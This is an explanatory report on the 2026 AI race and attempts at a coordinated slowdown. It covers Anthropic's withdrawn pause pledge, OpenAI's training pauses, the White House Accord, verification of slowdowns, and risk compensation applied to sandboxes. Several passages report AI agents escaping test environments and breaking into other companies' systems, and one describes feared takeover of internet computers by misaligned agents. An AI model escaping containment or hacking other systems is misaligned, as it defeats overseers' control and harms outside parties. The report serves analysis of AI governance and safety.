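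Anthropic's original policy said it would "commit to pause", but also that its board could approve changes, so the company followed its own procedure when it withdrew the promise. Still, others have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite before keeping it becomes difficult. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account.

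The damage to trust matters for the race as well as for Anthropic's reputation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is often possible only if each firm expects the other to hold back. The 2023 policy influenced rivals, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. Rivals may take Anthropic's next promise less seriously. Sam Bowman, another researcher at the company, said that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment of 2026, and that the new commitments still carried some weight.

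### Whether a careful developer should stay in front

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone depends on the belief that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead. Suppose a careful company's AI would be safe 90% of the time and a careless rival's 50%. If each is equally likely to win the race, the chance of a safe outcome is 70%. If the careful company works faster and raises its chance of winning to 80%, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 82%.

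But its rival may respond by speeding up too. If the faster race makes each company's AI 12 percentage points less likely to be safe, the chance of a safe outcome falls back to 70%, and any larger drop makes the world less safe than before. The argument for staying in front therefore depends on how much more careful the company is and how its rivals react.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has misjudged both. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November. Zarkesh published an updated version on 1 December.

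The letter starts from the view that Anthropic's founders and staff are sincere. People who believe that their company is more likely than others to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh describes a gradual change in which Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Mowshowitz also recalls the middle stage, when many people understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier, though he accepts that it may never have strictly said so.

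Zarkesh argues that this reasoning also gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, and judging them more kindly would weaken that justification. The incentive is personal too, because people who joined to do good find it painful to think their work may do harm. Zarkesh concludes that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its distrust made cooperation harder.

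The models of racing support part of this, because Armstrong's teams take more risks when they distrust their rivals. The new promises could strengthen the effect, since they also free Anthropic from its duty to delay when it has a low opinion of its competitors. But distrust can be justified, because a company that trusts a careless rival may slow down and let it win.

Zarkesh cites the withdrawn promise as an example of safety policy giving way to competition. He also cites the company's decision to drop a plan to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep business customers' data. The letter adds less evidence about the promise than might be expected from an insider, because it describes no internal discussion of the change and links to Williams and Freund for the facts. It is more useful as an account of how colleagues reasoned, especially how much justification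 seemed to be needed for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

Zarkesh has since become more trusting of OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes a passage in which the writer calls their earlier view of Altman "far too cynical". Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

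### How far competition explains the change

Anthropic says that it changed the policy because of other developers. The best support for this is in its new promises. It promises to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead, but not when a careless rival is close. Evidence about what a developer would do without competitors is rarely this direct. It is still only a statement of intent, and Anthropic has not shown in practice that it would give up months of revenue while in the lead.

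Competition also helps explain Anthropic's other reasons, which were ambiguous tests, slow governments and security that nobody yet knows how to build. A company without rivals would face the same difficulties, but it could wait until the tests and the security improved. Anthropic believed that competition made waiting dangerous, so it treated these difficulties as reasons to drop the promise.

Another plausible cause is that Anthropic was overconfident in 2023, when it promised to meet standards it hadn't yet defined. It might have retreated from some of them in any case. It had already narrowed one before version 3.0. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it decided that they didn't need to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from the large number of users who might get around the safeguards. That may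 be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

Anthropic stopped promising the strongest security because it doubted that it could achieve such security alone, and it told readers that it couldn't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Misplaced trust in containment therefore explains little about why it withdrew its promise to pause.

The revision didn't lower the protections on any existing model, so it is evidence that competition weakened a promise about the future, but only weak evidence that competition has yet made a model less safe. Anthropic also remained willing to hold back to some extent. Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work in late 2026, around the time it called for a shared slowdown. No rule required Anthropic to take these steps, so it remains free to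 reverse them.

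## Attempts to slow down together in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, arguing that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. That summer, staff at its main competitors said much the same about their own employers, and the debate turned to whether all the companies could slow down together.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, had already proposed linking joint pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It mentions a survey of 51 experts in which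 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic set demanding conditions for stopping and did not offer to stop first. Quartz (2026) reported that several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

### The July statement

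On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of the whole field. Mowshowitz reprints the full statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

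The statement doesn't bind anyone. The signatories didn't promise to slow their own work, and they proposed neither a speed limit nor an event that would trigger one. As The Decoder pointed out, they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and weren't calling for a pause. People who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive could therefore all sign it.

A first-day copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's company xAI was notably absent.

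The signatories see from the inside how their companies make decisions, so their statement gives some support to the claim that competition reduces precautions. Micah Carroll of OpenAI nearly made that claim outright, fearing that international competition would shrink "margins for error". But the signatories were a small, self-selected minority, and they described a general pressure without naming a test that anyone had shortened because of it. A company may also find it convenient to call a slowdown impossible when it would only be expensive.

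OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which makes its endorsement less of a concession.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was too mild. The signatories had listed security measures among the things extra time would allow. He objected that this would lead readers to think ordinary techniques could restrain machines that improve themselves. If he is right, a slowdown could itself encourage false confidence in containment, because people might assume the extra months had made it good enough.

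### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the newest models it intended to release. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report on the company's blog post, reported that the pause lasted two weeks. Some of the work had since resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour and check its protections. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

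Liu describes two triggers. One was that summer's series of test incidents, including OpenAI's own. The other was a sign that the forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework, which brought stricter internal security requirements.

OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. At that rate, a company with 120 units of computing power would spend 20 on monitoring and have 100 left for the activity itself, so it would get about a sixth less done.

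OpenAI's pause contradicts the idea that no company can risk slowing down alone. It came at a bad time commercially, when OpenAI was falling behind, which makes it more striking than a pause by a company with a comfortable lead. Liu cites press reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion.

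But the pause doesn't refute the first claim, because a careful decision can still be less careful than it would have been without rivals. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other companies, when continuing could have brought more damage, lawsuits and regulation. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm slows down if the danger is great enough, even if its rival keeps racing.

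The pause also seems not to have delayed the next product launch. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Astra came out 16 days after the announcement. To learn whether competition shortened the pause, outsiders would need to know how long OpenAI's safety staff wanted it to last and whether anyone argued for a shorter one because of a competitor.

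Some online commenters doubted that safety was the reason at all. They pointed out that a company could give the same explanation if a training run were going badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned. The triggers make its explanation plausible, but they don't rule out a second motive.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a separate escape on the 20th, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It still released GPT-6.2 in November. These pauses are evidence that a company under heavy competition can stop for a few weeks after a scare, but much weaker evidence about whether it could hold back for a year as a precaution.

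### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

By September, some lawmakers wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a statement released through the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

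Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He had previously called a substantial slowdown untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for wanting one now. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

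Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He believed a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

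The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
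3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company's conduct easier to check but doesn't require it to slow down. Anthropic therefore kept the freedom it had gained in February.

Altman supported deliberate pacing and outside scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Their support is weak evidence of what they would do, because a company can support a collective slowdown without giving anything up until the others agree to one. The Chinese government promoted cooperation but rejected the idea that AI governance was a contest China had to be stopped from winning.

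President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump repeated his refusal to slow AI down and pointed to the liability companies could face for unsafe products. His refusal was a serious obstacle because the second and third steps of Amodei's plan depend on government help.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

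- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that the models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

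The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of these terms limits how fast a company may improve its models.

The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how differently people understood the Accord. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

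Like Gan's common rule, the Accord could keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage, because their rivals would also pay for monitoring and audits. But this benefit is uncertain, because a company that quietly cuts back faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. That makes the outside auditor the most important of the four layers, since the company examines itself in the other three.

On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This might reduce pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would presumably want a return too.

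Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of AI development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps towards the framework. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

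### The case for racing on

Supporters of a faster race believe AI will decide which countries are rich and militarily powerful. They expect China to keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does. If American companies slowed down, they could lose the lead and, with it, the influence to insist on safety standards later. Axios adds that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are already closing the gap. Restraint by a few American companies might therefore do little to stop others from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

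Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he combines pacing with strict controls on exports to China. If the United States were nine months ahead and delayed its models by a year while China continued at full speed, it would end up three months behind. Amodei's extra year or two would use up the lead unless the lead was very large, export controls slowed China by a similar amount, or China also agreed to slow down.

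Others suspect that the companies calling for restraint want to protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further, comparing pacing to a moat that keeps competitors out. A shared slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. Audits can do the same, because a cost of $50 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up.

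After signing the July statement, O'Callahan (2026) replied to such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that critics might prefer to suspect hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing. But a sincerely meant rule can still favour the company that proposes it, so the rule's design is a better guide to whom it would benefit. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict the leader first, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would mainly hurt small ones.

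Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the national-security argument for racing in *Against Racing to AGI*. They argue that racing isn't in a powerful state's own interest. A race makes catastrophe more likely, partly because it leaves too little time for safety research and partly because it increases the danger of nuclear conflict. Winning may also bring fewer benefits than supporters assume, because the first state to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. Cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk.

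The second of these points matters most for the dispute with Trump. If whoever wins the AI race wins everything, enmity in Armstrong's terms is high, and a state has far more reason to gamble than if the loser can recover. Nobody knows whether the loser could recover, and a government that is unsure may race in case it could not.

Their argument is weaker if the other side refuses to cooperate, because a state may gain nothing by holding back alone, like the firms in the models of racing. Deterrence is meant for that case, but it requires each state to detect the other's progress in time and make a credible threat.

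Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, object to describing AI development as a race. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk in military AI. Engineers and governments had spent decades setting limits on acceptable risk for nuclear and defence systems. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the AI industry of replacing these limits with vaguer ideas of safety so that armed forces can adopt its models sooner. They conclude that weaker standards would damage American security, which the race is supposed to protect.

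Suppose a military standard allows one dangerous failure in a million uses, and a new AI system has one in a thousand. The armed forces would reject the system under that standard. But an official worried about China may instead ask whether waiting is more dangerous than using the system, and approve it. If a rival reasons the same way, each country can use the other's lower standard to justify its own.

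This criticism concerns military systems, so it isn't evidence that competition shortened any company's tests of a commercial model. But it shows how belief in a race can lead people to take fewer precautions, even if the rival is far behind or isn't racing. The same problem applies when the companies call for a slowdown, because they are also telling governments that a race is under way.

### What a shared slowdown would have to verify

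By the end of November, the companies had agreed that they might need to slow down together but had accepted no common limit on speed. Each slowdown was one company's own decision, such as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's postponement of a large training run. A few weeks of restraint is evidently possible without an agreement. The year or two that Amodei wants would be much harder, because each company would have to trust its competitors for far longer.

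The companies could limit computing power, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. But a company that finds a training method twice as efficient could double its effective compute without exceeding the limit. The companies could instead limit AI's role in AI research, which would come closer to the danger that worries Amodei, but that role would be harder to measure, as Anthropic's repeated changes to its own threshold suggest.

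Embedded evaluators could help with both. They could read a company's plans, watch its training runs and compare successive models before release. They could also tell whether a company had stopped a run for safety or because the run was failing, which outsiders couldn't tell in OpenAI's case in August. Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

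But the evaluators would need to be independent. Mills reports concern that they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. Companies also run thousands of partly autonomous agents, so a small team couldn't follow all of the work in real time.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products may be acting as a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named this as one of the difficulties, and Amodei wants government support for the same reason. Without that support, a company's lawyers might advise against an agreement that its chief executive had publicly called for.

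Evaluators inside American companies would learn nothing about Chinese companies. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government warn the other after something goes wrong, but not check what the other is training. Meeting Anthropic's June condition, that each participant can verify that the others have stopped, would require inspections or a technical way to monitor large data centres from outside.

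Verification also has to be fast, because a firm that races in secret extends its lead until someone notices. If its rival keeps to half speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, an auditor who comes once a year might not discover the cheating until the firm has gained six months. An evaluator who works there every day and notices within two weeks would limit the gain to one week.

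## Why a safety measure can lead to more risk

One worry about a shared slowdown was that people might assume the extra months had made containment good enough. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar mistake in road safety since the 1970s. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so a driver may drive faster and give up some of the extra protection.

### Car safety rules and the target level of risk

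In the 1960s the United States began to require safety equipment in new cars, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) found signs that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In an article from the same year, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, he based this on a forecast from the years before the rules. Peltzman also found that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

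Peltzman assumed that drivers rationally weigh the time saved or the fun of fast or careless driving against the added risk. Suppose a driver has a 10 in a million chance of dying on a trip, and a seat belt halves it. If the driver then speeds up until the chance is 7 in a million, the belt has helped less than its designers expected, although the driver is still safer than before. Pedestrians are in more danger than before, because the car is going faster and the belt doesn't protect them.

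The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in return for what they gain. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this target to a thermostat setting. Opening a window cools a house only until the heating responds. Similarly, in Wilde's theory, a safety device lowers the accident rate only until drivers respond by taking more risks, so a lasting improvement requires people to want less risk.

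Supporters of the theory point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, because drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous and took great care. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their earlier level.

In Wilde's theory, the risk people run can stay different from the risk they want only if they consistently misjudge the risk they run. In the same way, a house stays too hot if its thermometer always reads too low. Drivers can correct their estimates of risk as they see accidents, but people who trust a sandbox may take much longer to correct theirs, because the sandbox can have a weakness that no model has yet found.

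Critics object that Wilde didn't explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. That makes the theory hard to test directly, but its prediction that safety equipment brings no lasting benefit is easier to check.

### How much people compensate

Seat-belt laws provide some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare people inside cars with people outside them. Vrolix describes two large studies. Harvey and Durbin (1986) analysed monthly British figures from 1969 to 1984; the British law took effect in January 1983. Evans and Graham (1991) analysed deaths in 50 American states from 1975 to 1987.

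| Study | People in cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin, Britain | 23% fewer casualties among drivers | 7.8% more deaths | 13.4% more deaths |
| Evans and Graham, United States | About 8% fewer deaths | 8.7% more deaths | 14.3% more deaths |

The American increases come from states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence. In both countries people in cars became safer, which led Evans and Graham to reject Wilde's theory. The extra deaths outside cars fit Peltzman's explanation, but Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the ones they found because something else might have changed at the same time.

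Peltzman's conclusion about total deaths has held up less well. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved in cars. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted Peltzman's use of broad trends with studies of crashes, several of which had found large reductions in deaths.

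*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, it linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman would predict. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the use of risk compensation in HIV prevention, calls Peltzman's results erroneous.

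Experiments with individuals show that some people compensate for added protection by taking more risks. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch study in which people who normally refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. The article's author, who worked on an earlier go-kart experiment, thinks the effect is real but doesn't cancel the benefits of protection.

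The feeling of safety can even spread to risks that the protection doesn't cover. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them it was there to hold an eye tracker. The people in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet offered no protection.

Studies of actual cyclists disagree about whether helmets make them ride faster. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men rode faster with them but women didn't. It also cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) that found little evidence that helmets did any harm. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset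 the mask's protection only partly, if at all.

Taken together, these studies make partial compensation plausible and full compensation unlikely. James Hedlund reviewed the subject in a lecture published in 2000 and, as Vrolix explains, proposed four conditions for it:

- Visibility: people notice the safety measure.
- Effect: it makes the activity easier, or changes how they feel about it or how dangerous it seems.
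- Motivation: they have something to gain by changing their behaviour.
- Control: they are free to change it.

If any of these conditions is missing, people probably won't compensate by taking more risks. This helps explain why drivers respond more to antilock brakes than to airbags. They can feel better brakes whenever they stop hard, but an airbag does nothing until they crash. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, taxis with antilock brakes in Germany had no fewer accidents than taxis without them, and their drivers were more careless.

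### When a company overestimates its containment

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A company runs 10 dangerous tests a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, so its total risk is about 1% a year. It then builds a sandbox that it believes cuts the risk of each test by 95%, to 1 in 20,000. The sandbox actually cuts the risk by 80%, to 1 in 5,000. What happens next depends on how many more tests the company runs:

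| Tests a year | Growth in testing | Risk the company thinks it runs | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 45 | About 4.5 times (the square root of 20) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 5 times | 0.25% | 1% |
| 200 | 20 times | 1% | 4% |

If the company follows Wilde's theory, it increases testing until it believes its total risk is back at 1%, which takes 200 tests. Its true risk is then four times what it was before it had a sandbox. If the number of tests grows only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, the true risk falls by about a tenth. At 50 tests, the true risk is the same as before, because the sandbox actually makes each test five times safer.

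Risk increases only if a company overestimates how well the safety measure works and runs many more tests in response. A company that knew the true figure was 80% could run 50 tests and get five times as much research at its original risk. Risk would fall to a fifth if the company believed the figure was 95% but ran no extra tests.

The road studies mostly found weak responses, so they give little reason to expect a fourfold increase. But a company can also respond by testing a more capable model or removing its trained refusals. If such a change made each test 20 times as dangerous, the true risk would equal that of 200 of the original tests.

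A company in this position is worse off by its own standards, since it never wanted a 4% risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, prove that this can happen to someone who chooses rationally but underestimates risk. In their example, a person accepts some chance of harm in return for some chance of an equally large benefit. In the safer of two environments, the person means to take a 12% risk of harm but actually takes a 25% risk, for a 35% chance of the benefit. In the slightly less safe one, the person still means to take a risk of about 12% but actually takes only a 14% risk, for a 26% chance of the benefit. The less safe environment is better for the person, because the chance of benefit exceeds the chance of harm by 12 percentage points instead of 10.

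The example works only within a narrow range, because Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz chose a misjudgement that grows very suddenly. It shows that a safety measure can increase risk, but not that this is common. They also mention a real experiment in which young people who received extensive driving lessons had more crashes than those who received few or none. However, the better-trained group got their licences sooner and so may have driven more.

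### The argument that protection postpones failure

Even a protection that people judge correctly may do harm, according to the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They argue that work on AI safety may be like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

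1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

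A safety measure can increase the average damage from the first AI failure by delaying that failure until AI can do more harm, and in that case people shouldn't take the measure. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and this grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the first failure does 1.25 units of damage on average. A safety measure that halves the chance to 25% raises the average to 2.5 units.

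Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time. For AI, they consider three replies. An optimist expects safety to improve faster than danger grows, which would make failure avoidable. Someone who favours mitigation expects failures but tries to limit the damage, and Cappelen and colleagues count containment as mitigation. A holist looks beyond the first failure, perhaps because people will learn from it, because AI will do enough good to outweigh it, or because a catastrophe is coming anyway and people should prevent the smaller disasters before it.

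They raise three difficulties for the optimist. Safety depends on people, rules and switches that can fail. Safety also gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. They think the same difficulties limit mitigation, and that mitigation could also make things worse by delaying some failures until AI is more powerful.

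Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea even if the climber went higher, because the handles would help her hold on and also let her slow her fall. They also admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who hopes that one severe failure would make people stop for good.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the first failure indicates the total harm. A fall ends a climb, but AI development may continue after a disaster. In the example above, the safety measure doubles the average damage of the first failure. If development continues after that, with at most one failure a year, the measure still halves the expected damage over ten years, from 13 units to 6.5.

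Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist will attack a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that saving it is right, even though the first attack will then be larger, but say AI may be different. An early AI disaster could lead people to prevent later ones, and AI that seems safe may attract funding and become dangerous sooner. Both are possible, but the conclusion then depends on how people would respond to a disaster. After its July incident, OpenAI paused some training for only two weeks. An accident that killed 10,000 people would probably have a greater effect, though nobody knows how long it would last.

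The first premise is also doubtful. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that human error prevents the risk from shrinking forever. But even if it stayed at 0.1% a year, the first failure would take 1,000 years on average, and those years are worth having. The argument also no longer applies once AI could kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their reasoning holds only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal, and above that height a better grip can only help.

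A sandbox may increase risk if it holds every weak model but fails against the first strong one, because its owner misses the small escapes that would have served as a warning.

### Rivals and cheaper safety

Competition gives people another reason to take more risk when they are protected. In *Moral hazard in traffic games*, Pedersen divides drivers into "hawks", who drive aggressively, and "doves", who don't. When conditions become safer, dangerous encounters become more common.

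The standard game of hawks and doves shows how a safety measure can increase the total damage. Two drivers compete for a benefit worth V, such as going first at a junction. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets the benefit. If two hawks meet, one gets the benefit and the other suffers damage C. When C is larger than V, the share of hawks settles at V/C, where hawks and doves do equally well.

With V = 2 and C = 10, 20% of drivers are hawks. Two hawks meet in 4% of encounters, so the average damage per encounter is 0.4. If safer cars halve C to 5, 40% of drivers are hawks and two hawks meet in 16% of encounters. The average damage then doubles to 0.8, even though everyone judged the cars' safety correctly.

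An AI company could similarly spend what it saves on safety on a more capable model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come close to this question with a model of companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a company more likely to win, but a disaster is costly to all of them. Performance p and safety s are

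p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>.

X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as more of it is used. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

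If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, s changes by a factor of c<sup>α−θβ</sup>. When c is greater than 1, s therefore falls if θ is greater than α/β and rises if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the company uses four times as much computing power, a θ of 2 lowers s from 9 to 4.5 and the chance of avoiding a disaster from 90% to 82%. A θ of 0.5 raises s to 12.7 and the chance to 93%. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when identical companies compete, with cheaper computing power making them less safe if θ is above α/β and safer if it is below.

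This finding is about cheaper computing power, which can be used for performance as well as safety, so it doesn't show that cheaper safety alone makes a race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for many combinations of values and checked that the pattern held in each, but they didn't prove it mathematically.

Another finding concerns false confidence. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster. If one company greatly overestimates how easy safety is, a subsidy for computing power does more for safety when it goes to the company with the more cautious view. But if the companies disagree only a little about how easy safety is, subsidising the more cautious one often reduces safety.

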